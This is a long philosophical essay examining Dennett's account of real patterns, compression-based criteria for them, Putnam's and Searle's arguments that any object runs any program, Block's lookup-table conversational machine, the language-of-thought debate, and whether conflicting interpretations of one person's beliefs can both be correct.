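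Scientists do divide one dataset into pattern and noise in several ways. In records of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge that makes the sea about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys, caused by the uneven distribution of mass inside the Earth, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents produce smaller differences, such as the 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Anyone studying one of these patterns treats the others as part of the noise.

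McAllister argues that anyone who calls only some patterns real needs a criterion for telling which ones are. The criterion must not assume what structures the world contains or depend on anyone's choices or preferences. He holds that projectibility and economy of description both fail as criteria, and he also gives a reason for accepting every pattern. In his view, the world causes the whole of each measurement, so something in the world must cause each component, and each component is evidence of its cause. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

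The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which description is shorter. Measured to the nearest centimetre, heights that range over 20 kilometres take about 21 bits each. If the heights that remain after an oceanographer subtracts the bulge range over 150 metres, they take about 14 bits each. The formula for the bulge has to be stated only once, so subtracting it saves about seven bits on every reading. If the oceanographer instead subtracts a list of random heights between 0 and 20 kilometres, the list takes 21 bits per reading, and the remainder, which is just as irregular and ranges twice as far, takes 22. The description is then about twice as long as the bit map, and the list doesn't help predict the next reading.

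McAllister's causal argument does not rescue the random list either. Had the sea stood a metre higher everywhere, one could still have subtracted the same list, and only the remainder would have changed. Finding the list "in" the data is therefore no evidence about the sea. McAllister's own example from Einstein supports this. Physicists had treated moving a magnet past a conductor and moving a conductor past a magnet as two different phenomena. Einstein noticed that the measurements were the same in both cases and dropped the distinction. Likewise, a list that one can subtract from every possible set of readings makes no difference to them. The size of the remainder does vary from one set to another, but McAllister cannot appeal to this, because he holds that the remainder has no bearing on whether a pattern is evidence of anything.

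### What survives of his objections

Suppose a pattern fits one dataset with 10 per cent noise. On McAllister's account, it is projectible if it fits a later dataset with no more noise than that. If it fits with 20 per cent, he says, we have only learnt to revise our estimate of the noise, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. He is right about fixed cut-offs, but Dennett's test doesn't need one, because he asked whether someone who bet on the pattern would do better than chance. A bet on a bar code with 20 per cent noise would still easily beat chance, so the bar code should count as projectible, while a bet on the random list of heights would do no better than chance.

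McAllister also imagines an ultimate dataset containing every observation in science, and says that the order in which scientists made their predictions cannot affect what is real. That seems right, but projectibility doesn't depend on that order. Within the ultimate dataset, a projectible pattern is one that somebody could find in one part and use to shorten the description of the rest.

His objection to economy is that a change in the noise can hide a genuine structure from the compression test. It also covers a case in which an experimenter could choose the disturbances so that a bogus pattern compresses the data better than the genuine one. But if the experimenter arranges the disturbances to produce stripes, the stripes have a cause, and anyone who finds them has made no mistake. The case does show that compression tests a set of data, not what produced the data. Failure to compress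 is therefore weak evidence that the data has no genuine structure behind it, and successful compression doesn't establish what caused the pattern.

McAllister is also right that a single dataset can contain several real patterns. He objects that Ladyman and Ross's third condition allows only one, which is surprising because Suñé and Martínez found that it allows far too many. He seems to read the condition too strictly. The sea's equatorial bulge is simpler than its tides, but no one can calculate the tides from the bulge, so the bulge does not make the tides redundant.

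His best example of a signal hidden in noise fits the compression test too. Astronomers studying starlight from the ground used to disregard the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records. R. Elizabeth Griffin (2005) went back to those records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. The lines are not an arbitrary component of the noise, because ozone absorbs light at particular wavelengths and so its lines recur from one record to the next. A description that mentions them once saves bits on every record.

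### The rock and the wall

All these criteria apply to a record that somebody has already made of an object, such as a rock or a brain. A clever way of translating the object into a record can add a pattern to the record that was never in the object.

Hilary Putnam once proposed that pain is a functional state, but he later used such a translation to argue against that approach. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them.

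Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If *s*₁ to *s*₇ are the states it passes through in the seven successive minutes, we can define state A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and state B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". Under this translation the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton does. The same method would work for any other sequence. Searle (1990) similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that one could interpret a wall as running Wordstar, an early word processor. As Shagrir puts it in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, a human being and a rock would have the *same* functional organisation, which has absurd consequences if having a mind is a matter of functional organisation.

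The trick is also a problem for Dennett. The sequence ABABABA and its continuation are as compressible as a bar code. If any translation is allowed, the rock contains that real pattern and every other one.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that running a program involves more than passing through the right states once. The system must also be such that if it were in a state that counts as A, however it had got there, it would go on to one that counts as B. Putnam's rock fails this test because a warmer breeze at 12:03 might have put it into a state that his translation does not cover. Many programs also have states that they don't enter on a given run, and Putnam's method assigns nothing to those.

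Chalmers then tried to repair Putnam's argument by considering an object that contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the other settings of the dial can stand for the states that the automaton did not enter. Such an object does run every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each can only follow a fixed path from its starting state.

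Adding inputs helps less than one might expect, because an object that also keeps a record of every input it has received runs every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it is given, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine would count as running the second machine's program.

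Chalmers's solution was to require the object to have the right parts. He describes a state as a list of components, as a grid in the Game of Life is a list of cells. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies, for every possible combination of their states. A rock does not meet this condition. Chalmers admits that an object could wrongly pass his test if every part stored the complete previous state of all the others, and he leaves that problem for others to solve. With three parts, such an object would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, if it could exist at all.

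He also accepts that an observer can choose among several computational descriptions of one object, since most objects run more than one simple program. Whether each description is accurate is still objective.

Not everyone thinks this settles the dispute. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) fell back on the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. Chalmers had already conceded this but denied that it amounts to running the program. *Computation in Context* (2024) finds no clear winner among the replies to Putnam and Searle. It proposes that an object runs a program only relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient, and that relative to this, saying the object runs the program is no longer trivial.

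Bishop's weaker claim is not a serious problem for real patterns. Putnam's translation is a list of the states the rock happened to pass through during the seven minutes, so nobody can write it until those minutes have passed. It can't be used to predict anything about the eighth minute, so the pattern is not projectible.

### How long is the translation?

Tyler Millhouse proposed that a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. On his view, the longer the program has to be, the less real the pattern is, so reality is a matter of degree.

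*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) works out the idea for computers. An interpretation translates an object's physical states into states of a program, and the program's inputs into things one could do to the object, such as pressing a key. Whatever would be true of the program under other conditions must also, when translated, be true of the object. Among the interpretations that meet this requirement, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

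A computer chip does well by this standard. "High voltage is 1 and low voltage is 0" covers many of its parts at every moment, so the translation stays the same length however long the chip runs. Putnam's translation of the rock needs a new entry for each one-minute step. If each entry takes 100 bits, a run of a million steps takes 100 million bits, and anybody could have written down the resulting sequence of As and Bs without the rock.

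A clock is harder to exclude. Its states come in a known order, so a translator can read the time, run the program for that number of steps, and report the result. The translator has to contain the whole program, but it does not grow with the run. For a word processor, it is still far longer than the translator for a real computer. The clock also fails the requirement about inputs, since nothing one does to it corresponds to typing a letter. But a program that prints the digits of π is very short and takes no input, so by length alone the clock looks almost as good as a computer, even though the translator does all the calculating. Counting the translator's steps as well as its bits would reveal this, which is another reason to favour something like logical depth.

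The Santa Fe Institute illustrates Millhouse's view with a scan of a dead salmon's brain, which turned up a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The researchers who scanned it wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. The example illustrates luck at least as well as overcomplicated interpretation, because a scanner records a very large number of small regions and a few of them will match almost anything by chance. Scanning the fish again would probably have exposed the mistake, so projectibility is the more direct test here.

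A short translation also doesn't guarantee an interesting pattern. We could describe Dennett's lectern as wanting to stay where it is, and that translation could hardly be shorter. But the lectern fails Dennett's compression test, because "it does not move" is shorter than any description that gives it a desire. Millhouse's criterion therefore works better as an addition to Dennett's than as a replacement.

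| Criterion | What it excludes | What it still lets in | Does it depend on an observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: shorter than the bit map | Random data | Fragments, padded patterns, lucky savings | Not on who looks, but on which data somebody recorded |
| Ladyman and Ross: projectible and not redundant | Lucky savings, and patterns that a simpler one fully replaces | Padded patterns | On what physics allows a device to do, not on human abilities |
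| Suñé and Martínez: not dispensable | Padded patterns | Fragments and odd combinations | On which datasets count as genuine |
| McAllister: all patterns are real | Nothing | Everything | No, though scientists choose which patterns to study |
| Andersen: one can check for instances | Nothing, though useless patterns soon drop out of science | Perverse patterns | The definition does not, but the choice of patterns depends on their uses |
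| Chalmers: right parts, right behaviour under other conditions | Rocks and walls | Machines too large to exist | No, though observers can choose among several accurate descriptions |
| Millhouse: short translation | Readings that need a long list of special cases | Dull patterns such as the lectern's | Only through the choice of programming language |

Beliefs do better on these tests than their critics might expect. People use much the same method to work out what anyone believes, including strangers, so its length counts only once, whereas Putnam needs a new translation for each rock. The method also predicts what people will do next, and it covers what Jay would have done if Sally had cancelled. But it starts from what people say and do and the situations they are in, not from the states of their brains. Nobody has written a program that translates brain states into beliefs, so nobody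 knows whether such a program would be short, like the rule for the chip, or a long list, like the one for the rock.

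## Must the pattern in behaviour match a pattern in the brain?

Jerry Fodor expected the translation from brain states to beliefs to be direct. If beliefs are sentences in an inner language, anyone who could read that language would find Jay's belief about Sally in his brain, with one part standing for Sally and another for the party. Dennett imagined the instrument this would require, a "syntactoscope", which would detect the form of inner sentences but not their meaning.

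Dennett reads Fodor as saying that folk psychology gives us an unclear view of a pattern that exists much more clearly in the brain. Dennett's printed frames have a source of this kind, since the program that makes them draws perfect bars before it adds the noise. Fodor would say that the brain likewise contains an orderly process, which people's slips and observers' mistakes partly hide. Dennett agreed that scientific data often have this kind of source, but denied that they always must.

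### Sharp edges from a blurred process

Dennett made his case with another set of frames, in the fourth figure of *Real Patterns*. In the top frame, he scattered black dots at random around five evenly spaced positions, so that they thin out gradually on either side, without edges. He then applied a simple contrast enhancer, which repeatedly picks three dots at random, one above another, and gives all three the majority colour. After many repetitions, the frame contains bars with fairly hard edges.

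The arithmetic shows why. If each of three dots has an independent chance *p* of being black, the chance that black wins the vote is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

A dot with a 70 per cent chance of being black rises to 78 per cent after one vote, 88 after two and 96 after three. A dot that starts at 30 per cent falls to 22, 12 and 4. A gentle slope therefore turns into a cliff at the point where the chance was one half. (Dots in a frame only ten rows high soon stop being independent, so the real figures would differ somewhat.)

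A careful observer can still tell these bars from the original ones. The first program almost always puts its edges at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots along, while the second often misses by a dot. Dennett thought it could be reasonable to ignore this difference and call both patterns bar code, because that is the simplest description that works.

Dennett and Paul Churchland proposed that words sharpen thought in a similar way. Churchland compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a brain state that has four or five dimensions. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of a customer who asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. The customer had no number in mind, but if he names one, he will seem to have wanted exactly that many. Ordinary conversation makes similar demands on our beliefs more often than we notice. Because we often have to put our convictions into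 sentences, we easily suppose that they were sentences all along.

The frames prove only that a sharp pattern *can* have a blurred source. We would have to study brains to find out whether beliefs have one. But the proposal does fit animals without language. We predict that a mouse will go to the cheese, yet it is hard to say whether the mouse believes that there is *cheese* at the hole, or food, or something that smells good. Dennett and Churchland would expect this imprecision in an animal without language.

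Dennett was less hostile to Fodor's hypothesis than this suggests. In 1981 he separated the claim that there is an objective pattern in behaviour, which he considered beyond doubt, from the claim that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces it, which he considered merely plausible. The best argument for the second claim comes from engineering. Giving a machine ten per cent more words to recognise, or ten per cent more inputs, tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, a problem engineers call combinatorial explosion. The brain somehow avoids this, so it must represent things by some economical system that it can extend without limit, and human language is the only such system we know. Dennett thought that some loose version of the hypothesis would probably prove correct, but that every detailed model of a language of thought so far had itself run into combinatorial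 explosion.

### The language of thought today

The hypothesis has able defenders. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the case for it has grown stronger in the half century since Fodor proposed it. They list six properties that make a system of representation language-like:

- It has separate parts. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
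- Its parts keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects, which yields something true or false.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- It supports automatic inference, for example from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", without help from a spoken language.
- It has abstract symbols, such as one for a bottle of no particular shape or colour.

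A system can have some of these properties without the others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the properties tend to occur together, and find evidence of them in object perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in people's quick, unreflective judgements. They chose these areas because they seem the least language-like. They also accept that minds use other formats, including images and perhaps networks like those of deep learning.

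In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, one of about thirty commentaries published with the article, Lupyan (2023) argues that three of the six properties fit human beings poorly. Among children, only those who can read can count the words in a spoken sentence, which is surprising if speech simply expresses thoughts that already come in separate parts. In one experiment, people had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was being acted on, and about 40 per cent failed to discover the rule in the time allowed. Children under about five struggle to learn categories defined by even the simplest logical rules, and adults find rules of the form "one or the other but not both" notoriously difficult.

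This evidence against the claim about *automatic* inference is weaker than it looks. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that the rules of inference are built into how the mind works, and that the mind doesn't represent them. A person might therefore use "or" constantly in automatic inference and still find it hard to discover a rule containing "or" in a psychologist's cards. But if we discount failures on such tasks for this reason, we can't treat successes on them as support for the hypothesis.

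Two other commentaries take a middle position. Hartshorne and his co-authors agree that language-like representations are part of the best available explanation, but think we cannot understand them without its other parts. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023) treats the hypothesis as a source of models that are sometimes useful but always wrong, because the brain's mechanisms do not fully meet its requirements. This is close to Dennett's view of belief, but applied to representations in the brain.

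Quilty-Dunn and colleagues aim to show that many mental representations have sentence-like structure. Fodor demanded a separate sentence for each belief we ascribe, and that wouldn't follow even if they succeeded completely. Jay believes that Sally is under three metres tall, though he has presumably never thought about it. Fodor's followers can say that he would infer it from other sentences if someone asked. If so, the belief we ascribe is a readiness to draw a conclusion, and no single item in his brain corresponds to it.

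### A machine that looks up its replies

Even if the inside need not contain sentences, Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it still matters. He imagines a machine that converses by typing for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every series of sentences that could be typed in that time and kept those in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the judge types another sentence, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that match everything typed so far.

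The machine's replies would be sensible whatever the judge typed, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers, who did their thinking before the conversation began. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant, because the moves are the grandmasters'.

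Block thinks the method extends to all behaviour. If the senses can't detect differences below a certain size, a person's experience could take only finitely many courses in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot with that list would act just as a person would in every situation, so we could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we predict Aunt Bertha. Dennett wrote in 1981 that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a true believer, so he seems committed to saying that the robot has beliefs.

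Block rules out only certain inner processes, such as looking up every answer, and does not require any particular one for intelligence. He imagines Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our journals, until psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His machine is therefore a problem for Dennett, but it does not support Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences in the head.

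### How big is the table?

Block roughly estimates the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

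McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, worked out a stricter version. He limits the judge to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from the 10,000 commonest words, and estimates that this allows about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different inputs. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ of the tiny units of volume that physicists call cubic Planck lengths, so the table would not fit into it even for a single turn. Fifty exchanges would take more than 10¹⁸'⁰⁰⁰ entries. (McDermott's own total of 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰ appears to be a slip, since his figures multiply to more than that.)

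In Dennett's terms, the table is a bit map, because it records a conversational partner case by case. A person does the same job with a brain of some billions of cells, so the brain must be exploiting patterns in the cases that the table merely lists. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hájek that tests of intelligence require a program to be small enough that it must have compressed information about the world.

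### The thermostat that gains senses

Dennett argued that a system's behaviour limits what can be inside it. He admitted that his criterion of belief looks shallow, since it concerns only how well we can predict a system. But he claimed that it puts "a severe constraint" on the insides of anything that fully meets it. He illustrated this by imagining a thermostat being improved one step at a time.

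The ordinary thermostat would work equally well attached to a water tank, so it has few features that make its states about heat. Dennett first gives it more ways to find out about the temperature: an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Then he gives it more to do. It chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

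Each addition makes the device more complex inside. An eye that serves many purposes needs far more machinery than a detector of shivering, and each belief-like state now has to follow from some of the many other states and help produce others. The device also becomes harder to use for anything else. If someone moved the improved thermostat to a water tank, its senses would detect the new surroundings and its internal states would change. Dennett concludes that we can then say the device has a representation of its surroundings, or at least that one is implicit in its organisation.

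This is a good answer for any machine that somebody could build. Combinatorial explosion rules out storing a reply for every case, so a machine that copes with so many situations must keep track of them compactly inside. The answer doesn't settle the format, which might be a map, a set of sentences or a network.

### Does the answer cover merely possible machines?

Block replied in advance to the objection about size. He took the claim that intelligence consists in a capacity for sensible behaviour to be about the *concept* of intelligence, and an imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a concept. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could see that it was wrong without having a better one. He added, less seriously, that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons might write out the table and store it in a space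 the size of a head.

The improved thermostat doesn't help against this use of the example, because Dennett's argument depends on what engineering allows and Block has set engineering aside. If Block is right that his machine has no mind, and if Dennett's claim is meant to hold of every imaginable machine, then predictable behaviour can't be "all there is" to being a believer.

Some philosophers deny the second condition. McDermott argues that the table might have been produced by automatic rules that optimised a computer model of a mind by rewriting it as a list, so anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. But this kind of rewriting preserves a program's answers by moving the work to an earlier time, and Block's complaint was that all the work had been done beforehand. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues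 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. One version of the machine could be detected by its behaviour, because it stores a single reply to each remark, and two judges who typed the same things and compared notes would find identical answers. But a robot with a table for its whole life would never start again from the beginning, so judges could not test it this way.

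Dennett could add a condition that the mechanism be compact. Block foresaw a similar move and said that anyone who makes it has conceded his main point, because the condition concerns the system's internal workings. He is right, but the concession is small, because the condition only requires the mechanism to use shortcuts of some kind and leaves neuroscientists to find out which.

Block also gave an example that compactness does not exclude. A computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to move a robot as you would move. It reuses the same equations, so it avoids the table's exponential growth. Block thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating trajectories. This seems much less clear than the case of the table. The computer's states would depend on one another as your brain's states do, including under conditions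 that never arise. Nozick's Martian could sort them into the same groups she found in the broker's brain, whereas in the table she would find only a list of answers.

Philosophers now use large language models as a real case for asking how much behaviour can establish. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes such a model as a heavily compressed version of its training text, which makes it the opposite of Block's table. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models have inner representations by the standards of several leading theories, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in AI*, challenges researchers to log what a system believes and wants over time,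 using its mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

### Churchland's prediction and the cost of accuracy

Churchland agreed with Dennett that beliefs seem like sentences because of language, but he went further. He predicted that neuroscience would find a better pattern and that people would stop talking about beliefs.

Dennett called this a hunch. He granted that descriptions at the level of neurons must in the end predict some of what we dismiss as noise when we use folk psychology. But a description that detailed is close to a bit map, and a more accurate pattern can be less useful. He illustrated the trade-off with two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a frame. Jones uses the plain bar code pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found further order in the noise, so he makes far fewer errors but has to work hard at every prediction.

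Suppose that Jones is right 67 per cent of the time, as in frame E, and Brown 95 per cent. At even odds, with a pound on each bet, Jones gains 34 pence a bet on average and Brown gains 90. Jones will still earn more than Brown if he can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one. Engineers also trade some accuracy for speed when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

Dennett's reply is about which descriptions people would find worth using. It doesn't show that the less accurate description is true, so Churchland could accept it and still say that talk of beliefs is only a convenience. But Newton's mechanics succeeds because bodies at ordinary speeds behave nearly as it predicts, and Dennett would say that people likewise behave nearly as folk psychology predicts. The strength of that defence depends on how well folk psychology predicts behaviour.

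Psychologists have measured one part of this, the link between what people say they intend and what they do. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53, so intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If half the people in a group intend to do something and half do it, a correlation of that size means that a person's stated intention matches what they do about 76 times in 100. The bar code is about as accurate in frame A, where the noise is 25 per cent.

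A correlation between intentions and behaviour might arise because people who already exercise also say that they will. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore looked at 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) and behaviour by 0.36. Intentions seem to affect what people do, but by less than the correlation suggests.

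These figures leave plenty of room for a better theory. But the studies test how well people's stated plans predict what they do, often for hard things like exercise and diet, and folk psychology includes much more than that. For example, Jay's friends may confidently expect him to skip the gym even though he promised to go. The studies also leave out predictions that are too easy to be worth testing, such as that a driver who stops to buy wine will get back into the car. For Churchland to win his bet, a method based on the brain would have to predict the whole range of what Jay does better than people who know him can, at a cost that someone would pay.

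### How brains find the pattern

Gładziejewski uses brain science to support Dennett's account rather than replace it. He argues that people come to see a world of doors, cats and believers because their brains extract real patterns from sensory data.

The brain can't do this by computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no procedure can compute in general. Gładziejewski therefore uses a related quantity that is easier to work with. For a model *M* of some data *D*, the total description length is

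*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*),

the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. He compares three models of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each mistake and nothing for the instruction to repeat.

| Model | Bits to state it | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| "01101111" twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

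Of the three models he lists, the second wins because it has the best balance of brevity and accuracy. A fourth model, "01101110" twice, makes no mistakes and totals only 8 bits. The method is therefore limited, since it only picks the best of the models that somebody has thought of.

According to a family of theories called predictive processing, the brain constantly does something similar. It predicts sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and adjusts its model to reduce the error. An ideal compression code gives an event of probability *P* a length of −log *P*, so the model that gives the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data. A brain that looks for the most probable causes of its sensations is therefore compressing them. It represents a cat as one thing because the movement of the paws helps to predict the movement of the tail,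 whereas the cat's whiskers don't help to predict anything about a nearby pizza crust.

On this account, observers don't freely invent the patterns, because the order has to be in the data, but the data are the observer's own sensations. Gładziejewski accepts that a brain in a vat fed the same signals would find the same patterns, and that the senses alone cannot reveal what lies behind them. He also allows that some of what we perceive may be partly projection, as when we see a baby as cute. The account could therefore explain how Jay's friends come to see him as a believer without settling what is going on in Jay.

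Dennett's question of whether a successful description is true can also arise for descriptions of the brain. Gładziejewski assumes that predictive processing describes real mechanisms in the brain, but notes that some influential researchers regard its mathematics as only a useful modelling tool.

### What links the two levels?

In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995), the French philosopher Pascal Engel complains that Dennett avoided the hardest part of the subject, and he presents Dennett with a dilemma. Dennett says that the patterns we find from the intentional stance correspond to something objective in the physical world. If the two match systematically, there should be laws connecting the mental with the physical, and Dennett is moving towards Fodor's position or Churchland's. If they don't, the success of folk psychology is a coincidence. Engel compares this to Nicolas Malebranche's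 doctrine that mind and body stay coordinated without either acting on the other.

Dennett described the mind's patterns as transductions of physical order, as when a telephone turns an electric current into sound. Engel replies that a telephone works because a law connects the current with the sound, and he asks what the corresponding law is for beliefs. He adds that if there are causes at both the mental and physical levels, Dennett faces Kim's exclusion problem.

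The dilemma leaves out the possibility that beliefs are related to brain states in the way a gas's temperature is related to the arrangement of its atoms. Many different arrangements give a gas the same temperature, and physicists can explain why those arrangements behave alike in the ways that matter. The match is therefore systematic rather than coincidental, and temperature is still real.

Engel is right, though, that Dennett did not supply the explanation. Dennett distinguished two answers to why the intentional stance works on people. One, which he thought true but "strikingly uninformative", is that evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. The other would describe how the machinery in our heads produces such behaviour, and about that he wrote, "We just do not know." Selection gives us a reason to expect some match between the levels, which is enough to reject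 coincidence, but it doesn't explain how any particular brain achieves the match. That explanation might yet involve sentences, as Fodor hoped.

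## Can two conflicting accounts of one person's beliefs both be right?

If beliefs are sentences in the brain, as Fodor hoped, anyone who could read those sentences could settle a dispute about what a person believes. If beliefs are not sentences in the brain, two careful observers might disagree about someone's beliefs and find nothing in the brain or in behaviour to show who is right, a possibility Dennett accepted.

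### Brown, Jones and Ella

After the printed dots, Dennett has his two gamblers, Brown and Jones, use the intentional stance to predict what a woman called Ella will do. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but they idealise her in different ways, so their accounts differ in places. Each treats some of what she does as noise. In their most serious disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

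Suppose that both have answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions about what she will do.

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Brown wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The two accounts give the same answer to 80 of the 100 questions and different answers to the other 20. Each is correct on 80 questions overall, 70 where they agree and ten where they differ.

Dennett argues that even if Ella does kill herself, this wouldn't show that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones can attribute the wrong prediction to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Her suicide matters far more than her choice of meal, but that doesn't make it better evidence about which account is more accurate overall. Dennett grants that in the last moments before she acts, the evidence strongly favours Brown. But similar evidence would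 probably favour Jones just before an event that Jones predicted correctly and Brown didn't.

He doesn't think every account of Ella can be defended in this way. Someone who says she didn't know the gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, will soon need another excuse to support that one. An interpretation that needs ever stranger excuses is wrong. Jones needs no excuses, because he expected to be wrong about 20 times in 100.

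### What would break the tie?

If there were a pattern in who wins the disagreements, both men would have a reason to revise their accounts. Suppose Brown wins all ten that concern Ella's work and Jones wins all ten that concern her friends. A third person who followed Brown about work and Jones about friends would score 90. A rule that picked the winner in only 16 of the 20 cases would still score 86. But coin flips would do that well about six times in a thousand, so anyone who tried a few hundred rules would probably find one that fitted by luck. The rule would have to keep working on new disagreements to show that the pattern was real.

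Brown might also be the better predictor, but by too little for 100 questions to show it. If he would be right in 60 per cent of disagreements in the long run, it would take about 100 disagreements, and so about 500 questions, before his lead was clearly more than luck. Dennett means a tie that would remain however long the record grew. He accepts that in many cases one account would eventually prove more accurate, but denies that this must always happen.

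Each win has a cause, and one of Nozick's Martians could predict the win from Ella's particles. But the causes may have nothing in common that can be stated in terms of beliefs and desires. To use these causes, Brown and Jones would have to switch to the design or physical stance and give up the simplicity that made their accounts worth having. So when Dennett says there may be "no pattern in the victories", he must mean no pattern that an interpreter could use.

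The record suggests an objection that he doesn't consider. A third account may be better than either Brown's or Jones's, namely that Ella is in two minds about whatever they disagree on. Someone who has both men's accounts still can't expect to get more than 80 answers right, but she knows which answers to trust. Her answers are right seven times in eight when Brown and Jones agree, and half the time when they differ. In an ideal code, correcting the mistakes over 100 questions takes about 72 bits for someone with either man's account alone, and about 64 for someone with both.

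If someone can state that account briefly, it is the better interpretation, and the tie between the other two hardly matters. But it has to specify what she is in two minds about, and the shortest way may be to give both original accounts. In that case neither is redundant, even by Suñé and Martínez's strict criterion, because adding either one to the other makes the record easier to describe.

### Quine's translators and Davidson's thermometers

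The idea of such a tie comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he argued that translators starting from nothing could write two conflicting manuals for the same language that both fitted everything its speakers were disposed to say. No further fact would make one of them correct. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation. Davidson and Dennett both extended the idea to interpretation, because working out a stranger's beliefs from speech and behaviour is much the same task.

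Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius makes the conflict between the two accounts look harmless. The formula *F* = 1.8*C* + 32 converts readings between the scales without changing any claim about the weather.

Dennett called Davidson's analogy with temperature scales flawed. Two people who use different scales will place the same bets on tomorrow's frost, but Brown and Jones place opposite bets on 20 questions in 100, so no formula can turn one account into the other. The analogy does fit interpretations that describe the same beliefs in different words. Dennett saw nothing in Davidson's position that would prevent Davidson from also accepting more serious conflicts, like the one between Brown and Jones.

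Two interpretations can conflict even if they yield the same predictions. In another of Dennett's examples, two people agree about everything a machine will do, but each thinks it is running a different program. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. A designer's blueprint might settle the question for the machine, but nobody has a blueprint for Ella.

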